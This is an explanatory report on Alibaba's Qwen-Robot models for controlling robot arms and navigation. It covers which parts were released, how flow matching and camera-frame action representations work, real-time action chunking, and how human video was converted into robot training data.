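# Alibaba's Qwen-Robot models for controlling robots

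## What Alibaba announced and how robot models work

Qwen-Robot is a set of three AI models for robots. The Chinese e-commerce and cloud-computing company Alibaba launched it on 16 June 2026 as the "Qwen-Robot Suite", an offshoot of Qwen, its family of general-purpose AI models. Qwen-RobotManip controls robot arms, turning camera images and a written instruction into movements. Qwen-RobotNav steers machines that move around, including indoor robots and cars. Qwen-RobotWorld generates videos rather than controlling robots. It takes a picture of a scene and a sentence describing an action, and shows what would happen if a robot carried out the action.

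In its press release, published by Mid-East.Info as *Entering the Physical AI Era*, Alibaba claims "industry-leading performance" on dozens of benchmarks and says the models can handle unfamiliar tasks, places and objects. It says RobotManip ranks first on RoboChallenge, a benchmark that runs models on real robots. Alibaba Cloud's own blog post, *Qwen-RobotManip*, gives the winning success rate as 45% over 30 tasks, which is still some way from reliable. Alibaba also claims a threefold improvement in RobotManip's ability to transfer skills from one robot body to another, which matches the result on RoboTwin-XE, a simulated test that the Qwen team designed.

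Alibaba also says that selected cloud customers in the robotics sector are already piloting the suite, but its release doesn't name them or give any results. *Alibaba eyes physical world with its first suite of AI models*, Chen's article in the Alibaba-owned South China Morning Post, repeats the claim on the company's word.

Much of the press coverage used a slogan comparing the three models to a robot's hands, feet and brain. 华尔街见闻's *阿里发布首个具身大模型Qwen-Robot系列*, a Chinese financial news item, says they give robots dexterous hands, feet that know the way and a thinking brain. Gasgoo's *Alibaba Launches Qwen-Robot Series Embodied AI Large Models* (2026) gives the slogan in English, with RobotManip as the hands, RobotNav as the feet and RobotWorld as the brain. The first two labels are reasonable, but "brain" is a loose description of RobotWorld, which only predicts how a scene will look and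 doesn't decide what to do.

The *Qwen-RobotNav Technical Report* (2026) describes a system in which a fourth model from outside the suite, the general-purpose Qwen3.6-Plus, makes the decisions. It breaks a goal into smaller ones and calls RobotNav as a tool, much as a chatbot might call a calculator. In the press release's example of the same arrangement, a general Qwen model is asked to "check whether a green umbrella was left at Cotti Coffee". It plans the search, and RobotNav handles the navigation. Chen writes of "three interconnected layers", with RobotWorld simulating a scene before the robot acts. That is one way to combine the models, but the *Qwen-RobotWorld Technical Report* (2026) lists planning among "promising application directions" that need further adaptation of the model. The suite's three models are separate programs, and a customer can use any of them alone.

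### What Alibaba released and what it kept back

To run a model, an outsider needs its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Alibaba published a technical report on each model but released no weights. The phrase "purely open-source data" in the press release refers to the data RobotManip was trained on, not to whether the model can be downloaded.

RobotManip and RobotNav have public repositories on GitHub, the code-sharing site. On 29 July 2026, Qwen's GitHub page listed them as last changed on 29 and 30 June, with no programming language or licence shown for either. GitHub detects languages automatically, so the missing language suggests that the repositories held documentation and little or no working code. Without a licence, outsiders also lack general permission to reuse the contents. By contrast, the same page lists Qwen-AgentWorld, a project for software agents, with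 Python code under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence.

| Model | Main components | Size | Public by end of July 2026 | Not released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-RobotManip | Qwen3.5-4B and a part that generates movements | One version, around a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model | Report; repository with no listed licence | Weights |
| Qwen-RobotNav | Qwen3-VL and a small output layer | 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters | Report; repository with no listed licence | Weights |
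| Qwen-RobotWorld | Qwen2.5-VL and a 60-layer video generator | One version | Report; blog post | Weights, code |

Other developers have been more open. Alibaba mainly compares RobotManip with π0.5, a model that the US company Physical Intelligence published in 2025 and that anyone can download. *ManipScope* (2026), a benchmark paper from November, lists download addresses for versions of π0.5 and for models from two Chinese robotics companies, Galaxea and Dexmal. Sceptics can therefore rerun tests of π0.5 themselves, but for Qwen-Robot they have to rely on Alibaba's own figures or on the few contests in which someone else supplies the robots.

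Alibaba's press release calls the suite Alibaba's "first suite of Qwen-based foundational robotics models", but its summary shortens this to the "first Qwen-based foundational robotics models". The longer claim may well be right, but the shorter one is wrong because the same Qwen team had already published *Qwen-VLA* (2026) in May 2026, a report on a single model that handles both manipulation and navigation. The Chinese business outlet Yicai (第一财经) made a similar mistake in the headline of *阿里发布首个具身大模型Qwen-Robot系列* (2026), which announces Alibaba's first model for robots, though the article more carefully describes the first complete series in the Qwen family.

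The Qwen-VLA report argues that separate models for manipulation and navigation fragment the field, and it proposes one model for both. Within weeks, the team released a specialised model for each task, and these score higher than Qwen-VLA. On the harder setting of RoboTwin, a simulated test of two-armed manipulation, RobotManip reaches 92.5% against 87.2% for Qwen-VLA. On RxR, where a simulated robot follows written directions through a building, the largest RobotNav reaches 76.5% against 59.6%. But the training data also changed, and the largest RobotNav is a bigger model than Qwen-VLA, so the scores don't show whether specialisation helped. Qwen-VLA also set the pattern for the release by coming with a report and a repository but no weights, as *Qwen Announces VLA Model That Controls Robots Across Different Hardware* (2026) noted on 30 May.

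Alibaba presents the suite as part of a move from chatbots to agents that carry out tasks, first on computers and then in physical space. Jungco (2026), in *Alibaba Unveils Qwen's First Suite of AI Models for Robots*, gives a more commercial explanation. China already makes robot hardware in large quantities, and its technology companies now want to supply the software that runs on it, in competition with Google DeepMind, Nvidia and many start-ups. Robots that depend on large models also need computing power and simulation, which Alibaba sells. Keeping the weights private would fit a plan to charge for access, although Alibaba does not give that reason in its press release.

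### Why describing a cup is not picking it up

"Seeing is not acting," the Qwen team wrote in its announcement. A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text and produces text. Given an image of a kitchen table, it can name the mug and describe which way the handle points. A robot arm needs numerical commands instead. A typical command uses seven numbers to specify one tiny movement of the end effector (the working end of the arm, usually a gripper): how far to move along three axes, how far to turn about three axes and how wide to open. At 30 commands a second, a two-second reach takes 420 numbers.

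The Qwen-VLA report treats turning an instruction into movement as a problem of decompression. "Pick up the red cup" is only five words, but the movement may require hundreds of joint positions, so the model has to fill in the details the sentence leaves out. Some of those details aren't in the first image either. The robot can only tell whether the cup is slippery or heavier than it looks once the gripper has closed on it.

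*Democratizing Robot-Use Agents* (2026) reports that general VLMs such as GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 can now manipulate objects without robot-specific training, when other software turns their decisions into movements. But they are slow. In one assembly run in *Agent as Policy for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), a general model detected on its own that a tube kept falling over and changed its grip, but the run took 48.6 minutes, with about 33 spent on planning and reasoning and about 11 on robot movement. The case for a specialised model now rests more on speed, and on movements too quick to reason about one by one.

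The specialised kind is a vision-language-action model (VLA), which turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Most VLAs contain a VLM, with an extra part that produces numbers where the VLM would have produced words. In the notation of the Qwen-VLA report, slightly shortened, the model learns

p(y | o, x, e)

where o is what the cameras see, x is the instruction, e is a written description of the robot, and y is the next stretch of movement. Engineers call that stretch an action chunk. The robot carries out some or all of it, takes new pictures and asks for another. When *RoboHarness* (2026) tested π0.5, for instance, the model planned afresh after every five actions. A navigation model works in much the same way but predicts waypoints, which are future positions on the ground with a heading for each. RobotNav predicts eight at a time.

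A world model runs in the other direction. The RobotWorld report defines it as a function

s′ = f(s, a)

which takes the present state of the world s and an action a and returns the next state s′. A VLA has to choose the action, whereas a world model receives the action and works out the consequence. In RobotWorld the states are video frames and the action is a sentence. Its output is therefore something to watch, and no motor can follow it until another program has worked out the movements that would produce the video.

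### One errand

Suppose someone asks a wheeled robot with an arm to bring them a mug. A planner, which in Alibaba's design is a general Qwen model, turns this request into steps: find the mug, pick it up, come back, and hand it over. For the first step, the planner calls RobotNav in its object-search mode. RobotNav uses images from the robot's cameras to predict eight waypoints, the robot drives, and the cycle repeats until the mug is within reach. The planner keeps a record of where the robot has already looked so it doesn't search the same shelf twice.

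Then the planner sends RobotManip an instruction such as "pick up the mug by the handle". RobotManip predicts a chunk of arm movement, the arm moves, and new images come in. If the mug slips, the images show it still on the table, and RobotManip can try again in the next chunk. Alibaba reports that it does retry in this way. Once the mug is in the gripper, RobotNav guides the robot back and RobotManip hands over the mug. RobotWorld is not needed during the task, but it could have helped earlier by generating practice videos for the other models.

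The errand combines two separate demonstrations. The RobotNav report pairs a planner with RobotNav, mostly to answer questions such as where someone left a badge. In a demonstration on Alibaba Cloud's blog, another general model, Qwen-Omni, proposes tabletop tasks to RobotManip and judges the results. Joining the two is harder because errors compound. If each of the four steps worked nine times in ten, the whole errand would work about two times in three (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). For this reason, a success rate normally counts only attempts in which the robot finished the entire task.

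### Scarce data and what a test can show

Language models learned from text that people had already written for other purposes. No comparable stock of recorded robot movements existed, so someone has to produce each demonstration, often by steering a real arm by remote control, which is slow. According to *RoboHarness*, the developers of π0.5 had about 400 hours of data from mobile robots with arms, and 97.6% of the examples in the first phase of training came from other robots or from the web. Alibaba reports a much larger 38,100 hours for RobotManip, but 24,808 of those hours are synthetic, made by software that replaced the human hands in videos with robot arms.

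Existing robot datasets are hard to combine because each was recorded on particular embodiments, or robot bodies, with their own joints, reach, gripper and cameras. One laboratory records the angle of every joint, while another records the gripper's position relative to the base of its own robot, so the same lift of the same mug appears as two unrelated strings of numbers. The *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026) argues that adding more data in this state "produces interference rather than synergy", and much of the model's design tries to make the strings match.

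Developers generally train robot models in two rounds. They pretrain on a broad mixture of data, then fine-tune on examples from the robot or benchmark at hand. How much a test reveals depends on how far it departs from those fine-tuning examples. An in-distribution test stays close to them. For example, a robot trained with a particular mug on a particular table might be tested with that mug a few centimetres to the left. An out-of-distribution test makes a specified change, perhaps to the lighting, the wording of the request or the mug itself. The RobotManip report says that on standard in-distribution benchmarks, models with no large-scale robot pretraining do as well as models that have had it. In Alibaba's own results on LIBERO, a popular simulated benchmark, RobotManip scores 99.1% and a version without the robot pretraining scores 98.2%. That difference is too small to show how much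 the model gained from 38,100 hours of data.

A robot test can be called zero-shot because the model has had no training examples of the task, or because it has had none from the robot. In one of Alibaba's physical trials, RobotManip attempted four tasks on an arm called ARX without having been trained on demonstrations of those tasks on that arm. The fine-tuning data did include 130 demonstrations of other tasks on ARX and about 6,000 demonstrations from a different robot, so the combination of task and robot was new, but the robot was not. This is a useful test, but much easier than controlling a robot that is absent from the training data.

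### From RT-2 to Qwen

The idea of building a robot controller out of a VLM is about three years old. In 2023 Google DeepMind made RT-2 by training models that had already learned from web images and text to output robot actions as if they were words. This let some of what the models had learned from the web carry over to the robot. In 2024 OpenVLA gave researchers a similar model that was open. *Unifying Embodied Foundation Models via a Model-to-Policy Formulation* (2026) describes how OpenVLA joins two image encoders to a language model and produces the seven-number commands described above. Later in 2024, Physical Intelligence's π0 added a separate "action expert" to the VLM to generate movements, instead of outputting them as words. The action expert starts from random numbers and refines them in a few steps into a smooth stretch of motion, a technique called flow matching. In 2025 the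 company followed it with π0.5, which was trained on a wider mixture of data so that it could work in homes outside its training data, and Nvidia released GR00T for humanoid robots. RobotManip keeps the basic arrangement of π0, with Qwen3.5-4B as the VLM and a flow-matching part to generate the movements.

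## How Qwen-RobotManip turns images and instructions into arm movements

Suppose RobotManip is controlling an ALOHA, a tabletop robot with two arms, and someone asks it to "pick up the mug by the handle". The robot sends the model a picture from each of its cameras and readings of its joints and grippers. Qwen3.5-4B first processes the pictures and the instruction, and the much smaller action expert then produces the movement, which the model returns as an action chunk.

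Qwen3.5-4B cuts each picture into patches and turns each patch into a token, a list of numbers that represents a small piece of the input. It puts these tokens in one sequence with the tokens of the instruction, so when the network processes the word "handle", it can use information from the patches that show a handle. The model's last layer produces 2,560 numbers for each token, which then go to the action expert.

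The joint readings bypass the Qwen model and go to a small separate network, which encodes them and places them in front of the tokens that will become the movement. The action expert, a diffusion transformer with ten blocks, then processes this sequence. In each block, the movement tokens exchange information with one another and with the joint readings, so the plan for the left arm can depend on the right arm. The movement tokens also receive information from the Qwen model's output, from the image tokens in one block and the instruction tokens in the next.

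Based on its published dimensions, the expert has an estimated 100 million or so parameters, about a fortieth as many as the Qwen model, according to reading notes on the Fontaine blog (August 2026). Its small size helps because the expert runs several times for each chunk, while the Qwen model runs once.

### Flow matching

A network that outputs a single best guess has trouble when two movements would both work. Suppose a vase stands in front of the mug, and the arm passes it on the left (−1) in half the demonstrations and on the right (+1) in the other half. A network that minimises its squared error will learn to output the average, 0, which sends the arm into the vase. Flow matching avoids this because its random starting point leads it towards one of the movements that work.

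In training, the Qwen team takes a chunk a from a real demonstration and a chunk of random noise ε of the same size, and mixes them:

x_t = (1 − t)ε + t·a

At t = 0 the mixture is pure noise and at t = 1 it is the demonstration. The action expert receives the mixture, the value of t, the joint readings and the Qwen model's output. From these it has to predict the velocity

v = a − ε

which points straight from the noise to the demonstration. Training reduces the squared difference between the predicted velocity and the true one. The team draws t at random in a way that favours the noisier mixtures, with an average of 0.4.

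When the robot is working there is no demonstration to mix in. RobotManip starts from fresh noise, asks the expert for a velocity, moves a quarter of the way along it and asks again. After four of these Euler steps, the noise has become a movement:

x_(t+¼) = x_t + ¼·v(x_t, t)

One number in the chunk, for example, is the sideways movement of a gripper. The team rescales its data so that nearly all values fall between −1 and 1. If the only good answer is 0.8 and the noise is −0.4, the ideal velocity is 1.2 throughout, and each of the four steps adds 0.3. The number goes from −0.4 to −0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. Because there is only one good answer, a single full step would also reach 0.8.

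The vase makes the extra steps useful. For noise from a standard bell curve and demonstrations split evenly between −1 and +1, the ideal velocity works out as (tanh(xt/(1 − t)²) − x)/(1 − t). Following it from a starting value of 0.4 gives:

| Step | t | Value before | Velocity | Value after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.40 | −0.40 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.30 | −0.22 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
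| 4 | 0.75 | 0.35 | 2.60 | 1.00 |

The value first moves towards the middle, since either side is still possible, and then moves to the right. A start at −0.4 would end on the left, at −1. But four steps aren't always enough. A start at 0.05, almost midway between the two routes, ends at 0.50, which matches neither route. With ten smaller steps it reaches 1.00. More steps therefore give a cleaner choice between alternatives, but they require more computing before the robot can move.

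RobotManip does this for every number in the chunk at once. The expert processes the numbers together, so the whole path should go round the same side of the vase.

### One template for different robots

The numbers in a chunk need a fixed order so that the model can learn from more than one kind of robot. RobotManip uses a template of 80 slots for both states and actions. Each of two arms gets a block of 29 slots, with seven for joint positions, nine for the pose of the end effector, one for the gripper and 12 for the finger joints of a robotic hand. The other 22 slots are reserved for things like the speed of a wheeled base.

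The template describes a pose with nine numbers, three for position and six for orientation. Three angles could also describe orientation, but an angle can jump from 359° to 0° when the gripper has barely turned, and networks learn smooth quantities more easily. For actions, where the turn is usually small, the team uses three numbers for rotation.

The state of a Franka, a common research arm with seven joints and a gripper, fills 17 of the 80 slots. The state of an ALOHA with six joints in each arm fills 32.

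| Part of the template | Slots | Filled by a Franka | Filled by an ALOHA |
|---|---|---|---|
| First arm: joints | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| First arm: end-effector pose | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| First arm: gripper | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| First arm: fingers | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Second arm, same four fields | 29 | 0 | 16 |
| Reserve | 22 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 80 | 17 | 32 |

The remaining slots hold zeros. Those zeros don't describe anything, and a model that trained on them would learn, for example, that a Franka has a second arm which never moves. So the team attaches a mask, a matching grid of ones and zeros, and computes the error only where the mask holds a one:

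loss for one example = Σ m·(predicted v − true v)² / Σ m

Here m is the mask, and the sums run over every slot and every time step in the chunk. Dividing by the number of filled slots gives each example the same weight, so an ALOHA demonstration doesn't count for more than a Franka one just because it fills more slots.

The mask also removes bad data. If the team's filters flag one time step as faulty, the mask drops that step and all the later ones in the chunk. In videos of people, it drops an arm's data from the moment its hand leaves the picture, since any position after that would be a guess.

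The template always puts the third joint in the third slot, but turning that joint by 20° moves the gripper one way on a Franka and another way on an ALOHA. The end-effector numbers are better suited to sharing across robots, because "5 cm to the right" makes sense for any arm. However, the direction that counts as "right" depends on the frame of reference, which has to be specified.

### Movement as the camera sees it

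Robot datasets usually measure movement from the robot's own base, and *Grounding Actions in Camera Space* (2025) points out that this ties the numbers to one setup. For example, two robots might both use a first axis that points forward, a second that points to the robot's left and a third that points up. The camera looks over robot A's shoulder, while robot B faces it from across the table. If both robots move their grippers 5 cm toward the right of the image, the movement is recorded as −5 cm on A's second axis and +5 cm on B's.

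The right side of the image is A's right, so the dataset records (0, −5, 0). The same side is B's left, so the dataset records (0, 5, 0). The motion looks the same in both images, but the recorded numbers are opposites. A model that couldn't tell the two setups apart would average the two records and learn to stay still.

RobotManip instead measures the movement along the camera's axes, which point right, down and away from the lens. The movement is then (5, 0, 0) for both robots. Ordinary software has to convert this back to (0, −5, 0) for A and (0, 5, 0) for B, and work out the joint angles that will produce the movement.

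The full formula has to handle turning as well. If R is the orientation of the gripper as seen from the camera, and Δp and ΔR are its movement and rotation along its own axes, the action consists of

movement = R·Δp and rotation = R·ΔR·Rᵀ

This formula uses only the direction the camera points, not its distance from the gripper. The team considered a more compact version from *Grounding Actions in Camera Space*, which does use distance. In that version, a gripper 80 cm from the camera that turns 10° on the spot can appear to move about 14 cm. The compact version removes differences in where datasets place the centre of the gripper, but the team rejected it because it produces more extreme values and is more sensitive to errors in the camera's position. *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (2025), an earlier model with camera-frame movements, also adjusted its formula to reduce the effect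 of such errors.

The method requires each camera to be calibrated, which means measuring its lens properties and its position and direction relative to the robot. This has to be done both for the training data and on the robot that will use the model, and again if the camera is bumped. If the measured direction is 5° off, a 5 cm movement misses by about 4 mm, which may not matter, but a 30 cm reach misses by 2.6 cm and could knock the mug over. The model can correct some of this error as it receives new pictures.

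Many datasets lack these measurements, so RobotManip also uses a yes-or-no signal to indicate whether calibration is available. If it isn't, the action expert switches to movements relative to the robot's base. This lets the team use more data, but it loses the match between numbers and images that made the method attractive. The model can also control joints directly. The team used joint control for its winning entry in RoboChallenge, so that result doesn't show how well camera-frame control works.

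Most robots have several cameras, so RobotManip needs information about which one defines "right". The team varies this choice at random during training. A single arm may use any outside camera or the one on its wrist. On a two-armed robot, either both arms share one view, or each uses its own wrist camera. The action expert also receives the position and direction of every camera, encoded so that only the relation between two cameras matters, not the choice of a zero point in the room. It can therefore use an image from the left wrist camera when planning a movement measured from the head camera.

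Other teams have made different choices. *Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA* (2026) measures movement relative to the gripper, which avoids the camera calibration. But if one robot holds its gripper upright and another holds it on its side, the same visible motion gets different numbers again. *From Fixed to Free Cameras* (2026) keeps camera-frame movements and has the model estimate the camera's position and direction. Users would not have to measure them, but a wrong estimate would still send the arm the wrong way.

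*H-VLA* (September 2026) uses camera-frame movements much as RobotManip does, but it measures each step from the one before. RobotManip measures every step in a chunk from where the gripper was when the chunk began, so a small error in one step doesn't carry over into later ones.

Robots still differ in their reach and joints, so moving 5 cm to the right may be easy for an ALOHA but impossible for an arm that is already fully extended.

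### The prompt and the execution history

RobotManip doesn't pass the user's sentence to the Qwen model on its own. It puts it in a short form with five fields:

- the robot, such as "robot_aloha"
- the instruction
- the expected length of the task in time steps, rounded into bins of 500
- the number of frames per second
- whether the camera stands on the arm's side of the table or opposite

A task with a length of 1,000 steps at 30 frames per second, for example, takes about 33 seconds. Doing the same task in 500 steps would require quicker movements. During training, the team leaves out the robot, length and frame-rate fields 15% of the time so that the model still works when a user can't supply them.

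The form specifies the kind of robot but not how the individual robot behaves. Two ALOHA robots may differ in how quickly they respond or how firmly they grip. The team built a second version, RobotManip-Context, which also receives a record of what the robot has recently done. Each entry covers one earlier chunk and contains the pictures from that moment, the joint readings and the actions that followed. The Qwen model processes the old pictures along with the current ones. Two small networks convert the joint readings and actions into tokens, which are added to the end of the Qwen model's input.

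The weights don't change during this process. The method resembles giving a chatbot a few examples in its prompt, and Alibaba Cloud describes the history as an implicit way of identifying the robot. The history is less useful as a memory, since the team tested the idea with only one earlier chunk.

Showing the model its past movements creates a problem in training, because a robot's next movement is usually similar to its last one. A model that always sees the last chunk can get a low training error by copying it. Copying fails on a real task, because the arm has to change what it is doing when it reaches the mug, by stopping and closing the gripper. When the team trained the model with the last chunk always visible, the training error was low but the robot often failed.

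The solution was to take the history from a random point in the same demonstration during training. A chunk from 20 seconds away is a poor guide to the next movement, but it still shows how fast the robot moves and how it tends to grasp things, so the model has to learn from those instead. In use, RobotManip-Context always gets the most recent chunks, which the random histories in training also sometimes included.

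At the start of a task there is no history, so the model receives zeros instead. The team noticed that robots then tended to hesitate before moving. It attributes this to the model having learned to associate a history of little movement with staying still.

The Context version also needs more flow-matching steps. Its movements were jittery with four steps, but ten removed the jitter. The team thinks this is because including history makes the set of possible movements more complicated. In the vase example, four steps may leave a number between two good answers, while ten would bring it to one of them. The extra steps and longer input add computing time, so the version without history remains the better choice when a robot has to respond quickly.

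The team writes that it is releasing both versions so users can pick one. But according to the project's GitHub page, as quoted in the Fontaine notes, there is "currently no plan to release the model weights" for RobotManip or RobotNav.

### Training on movement and language together

Training a VLM to produce movements can damage what it learned earlier. For example, if every demonstration with a mug on the table ends with the robot picking up the mug, the instruction adds no information. The model can then learn to ignore the instruction and pick up the mug even when someone asks for the spoon.

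To counter this, the team keeps training the Qwen model on ordinary tasks with images and text while it learns to control robots. The training data is nine parts robot data to one part image-and-text data, which includes questions about pictures, reading printed text and locating objects. In one kind of exercise closer to robot work, the model looks at a robot's camera images, describes the scene, judges how far the task has got and names the next action. This exercise trains only the Qwen model, and RobotManip doesn't write out such reasoning while it controls an arm.

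The combined loss is

L = L_FM + 0.1·L_VLM

where L_FM is the flow-matching error and L_VLM measures how badly the model predicts the next word in the image-and-text data. The two settings do different jobs. The 9:1 ratio fixes how often each kind of data appears, and the weight of 0.1 fixes how much the language error counts when it does. Both are small enough on the language side to leave movement as the main task.

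Training uses errors in the predicted movements to adjust the weights of both the Qwen model and the expert, so the Qwen model can adapt how it processes images to controlling the arm. The language training is needed because these adjustments could otherwise weaken the Qwen model's existing abilities. To save computing, the team runs the Qwen model once on each robot example, then trains the expert on eight different mixtures of noise and that example's movement.

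The protection normally ends with pretraining, because the team uses only L_FM when it fine-tunes RobotManip for a particular robot or benchmark. It did this in its main tests to match how other groups fine-tune their models, but it offers continued training on language as an option. A customer who fine-tunes on a few repetitive demonstrations would have good reason to use that option.

### Planning the next chunk during the current one

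The Qwen team runs RobotManip on a remote server, which receives images from the robot and sends back movements over WiFi. Both the computation and the transmission take time. According to *DiscreteRTC* (2026), a robot typically needs a new command every 20 to 50 milliseconds, while a version of OpenVLA that its developers had optimised for speed took 321 milliseconds to produce its actions on a data-centre chip.

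Action chunks help because the model produces many commands at once. But in the conventional arrangement, as *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026) describes it, the robot finishes its current stretch of movement before sending new pictures, then waits for a response, so the arm stops and starts. If the robot asks for the next chunk early and switches as soon as it arrives, the two chunks may conflict. For example, if the old chunk was taking the arm around the left of a vase and the new one goes around the right, switching halfway would jerk the arm across.

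RobotManip uses real-time chunking, a method that Black, Galliker and Levine developed at Physical Intelligence and described in *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (2025). The robot requests the next chunk of actions while it is still carrying out the current one, and the model has to make the two fit together. The method needs no retraining because it only changes the flow-matching steps.

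Their tests with π0.5 give an idea of the timing. A chunk held 50 actions of 20 milliseconds each, one second of movement in all. Computing a new one took 97 milliseconds, and a wired local network added 10 to 20, so about six actions would go by before the new chunk was ready. Suppose the robot asks for a new chunk every 25 actions:

1. The robot sends its pictures and carries on with the 25 actions left in the old chunk.
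2. The model fixes the first six actions of the new chunk to match the old one, since the robot will have carried them out by the time the answer arrives.
3. For the next 19 actions, where the two chunks still overlap, it pulls the new plan towards the old one, strongly at first and then less and less.
4. It generates the last 25 actions freely.

At each flow-matching step, the method estimates what the finished chunk will look like, compares the overlapping part with the old chunk and adjusts the velocity to bring the two closer together. A new chunk that begins by passing the vase on the left will then tend to continue on the left, unless the new pictures show a good reason to change. With this adjustment, the same model needed 97 milliseconds instead of 76.

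Black and colleagues compared real-time chunking with stopping between chunks and with averaging overlapping chunks, in 480 attempts at six two-armed tasks such as lighting a candle and plugging in a network cable. When they added 100 or 200 milliseconds of delay, the robot worked as fast as before with real-time chunking but got steadily slower when it stopped between chunks. Averaging made the arms shake so badly at those delays that it triggered the robot's safety stop. This is good evidence that the method works on π0.5, which also uses flow matching. The Qwen team gives no timings for its own setup, and WiFi may be slower and less regular than the wired network in these tests.

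Real-time chunking keeps the arm moving smoothly, but it doesn't make the robot react sooner, because the six fixed actions are based on older pictures. In the example above, if something happens just after the robot sends its pictures, the next request goes out half a second later, and the answer takes more than another tenth of a second to arrive. Sending requests more often shortens the delay. If the model starts again as soon as it finishes, the delay falls to about a quarter of a second, but the server is busy all the time.

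The Qwen team says that the fixed chunk length and the delay limit RobotManip's use in tasks that require reactions in under a second. A mug that slides off an 80 cm table hits the floor in about 0.4 seconds, so RobotManip is poorly suited to catching it, though it may well try again when a mug slips back onto the table.

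## The training data behind Qwen-RobotManip

Robots produced less than a third of the 38,100 hours of movement that RobotManip learned from. Most of the rest is video of people that software redrew with robot arms. The *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* breaks the total down as follows:

| Type of data | Hours | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Robots with one arm | 3,808 | 10% |
| Robots with two arms | 6,744 | 18% |
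| Mobile and humanoid robots | 868 | 2% |
| First-person video of people | 1,933 | 5% |
| Synthesized from that video | 24,808 | 65% |
| Total | 38,161 | 100% |

The robot demonstrations total about 11,400 hours and come from nine open datasets. The largest, InternData-A1, has more than 3,600 hours, all simulated. AgiBotWorld-Beta has about 2,400 hours from a two-armed humanoid, and RDT-1B has only 29 hours, from an ALOHA robot. About 7,800 hours of the demonstrations come from physical robots, which is roughly a fifth of the whole training corpus.

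The human video comes from three collections. *EgoDex* covers 194 tabletop tasks, from tying shoelaces to folding laundry, and the team used 732 hours of it. The people in it wore Apple Vision Pro headsets, which tracked their hands. Another 247 hours, from VITRA, show cooking, cleaning and other everyday activities. The largest share, 954 hours, comes from a dataset that Punamiya, Kareer and colleagues (2026) introduced in *EgoVerse*. The team used only the part contributed by companies, which recorded people indoors with head-mounted cameras.

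### One video, 15 robots

All 24,808 synthesized hours come from the same 1,933 hours of human video. If a person in one of the videos picks up a mug, the corpus can contain that movement 16 times, once with the person's own hand and 15 times with different robots. The copies add variety in the type of arm, but the mug, the kitchen and the path of the hand don't change. If each human movement counts only once, the corpus holds about 13,350 hours, roughly a third of the headline figure.

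Alibaba Cloud calls the synthesized data the "primary scaling engine". Other results suggest that adding robots is a poor substitute for adding video. Punamiya and colleagues found that the variety of scenes in human video mattered most for generalising to new environments, and redrawing a video with a different robot arm doesn't add new scenes. *Ego2Robot* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by much of the same Alibaba team, compared pretraining on one converted robot body with pretraining on 15. Using 15 raised success on a simulated test only from 31.7% to 33.5%.

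A source's share of the hours can also differ from its share of training, because developers can draw on some sources more often than others. In a smaller experiment on the value of converted video, the Qwen team used seven parts robot data to three parts converted video. The team doesn't give the ratio for the finished model, so the synthesized data may have made up much less than 65% of RobotManip's training.

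### Turning a hand into a gripper

Before RobotManip, *H2R* (2025) had already replaced human hands in first-person video with robot arms, mainly to train the part of a model that processes images. The Qwen team uses its own converted video to train movement as well, so it needs to know where the gripper should be in every frame.

The conversion starts from 21 tracked points on each hand, including the wrist and fingertips. Most robot grippers have just two jaws. The thumb stands in for one of them, and a "virtual finger" between the index and middle fingertips stands in for the other:

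virtual finger = 0.7·index + 0.3·middle

gripper position = ½·(thumb + virtual finger)

gripper width = |thumb − virtual finger|

Suppose the thumb tip is at (0, 0, 0), the index fingertip at (4, 2.4, 0) and the middle fingertip at (4, 4.4, 0), all in centimetres. The virtual finger is then at (4, 3, 0), because 0.7 × 2.4 + 0.3 × 4.4 = 3. The gripper goes halfway between that point and the thumb, at (2, 1.5, 0), and opens to √(4² + 3²) = 5 cm.

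The gripper also needs a direction. The team builds three perpendicular axes from the hand:

z = s·(thumb − virtual finger) / width

y = (z × d) / |z × d|

x = y × z

Here d points from the wrist to the virtual finger, × is the cross product, and s is 1 for a right hand and −1 for a left hand, so that both hands follow the same convention. The z axis runs along the line between the jaws, y is perpendicular to the plane of the hand, and x points in the direction the gripper approaches an object. If the hand in the example is a right hand with its wrist at (2, 1.5, −15), x is (0, 0, 1), so the gripper points straight ahead, as the hand does.

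Hand tracking jitters from frame to frame, so the software smooths the positions, widths and angles over time. When the thumb and virtual finger are less than 1 cm apart, the line between them is too short to give a reliable direction, so the version that Wang and colleagues describe keeps the last reliable one.

This reduces a whole hand to a position, a direction and a width. It works well enough for picking up a mug by the handle, but it loses most of the separate finger movements a person uses to tie shoelaces. Grippers also open less widely than hands. A person who holds a mug round its body may have thumb and fingers 9 cm apart. According to the specifications Wang and colleagues list, only two of the 15 robots have grippers that open that far, and the WidowX's opens only 5.5 cm.

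### Replacing the arm in the picture

The video still shows a human arm. An image-segmentation model called SAM 3 finds the arm in each frame, and a program called ProPainter fills in the area it covers using the frames before and after. If the arm moves across the table, an earlier frame may show what was behind it. But if the fingers cover a mug's handle for most of a clip, ProPainter has to estimate what the handle looks like.

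Next, the software needs somewhere to put the robot. A hand in a video has no base bolted to a table, and a badly placed robot couldn't follow it. The software tries a grid of base positions around the movement and tests each one on a selection of frames, including those where the hand is furthest out. It picks the base with the highest score:

score = frames in which the robot can reach the target pose / frames tested

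It repeats the search for every robot, because a base that suits a long arm may leave a short one out of reach.

Wang and colleagues give a more detailed version, in which the grid has 245 positions and 45 orientations for each arm, or 11,025 combinations. They also subtract a penalty of 5·|ρ − 0.65| from the score, where ρ is the average distance from the base to the gripper as a fraction of the arm's full reach. With this penalty, a base that misses a few test frames can score higher than one that reaches them all with the arm close to its limit. For example, a base that reaches all 20 frames with the arm at 75% of its reach scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, while a base that misses two of them but keeps the arm at 65% scores 0.9.

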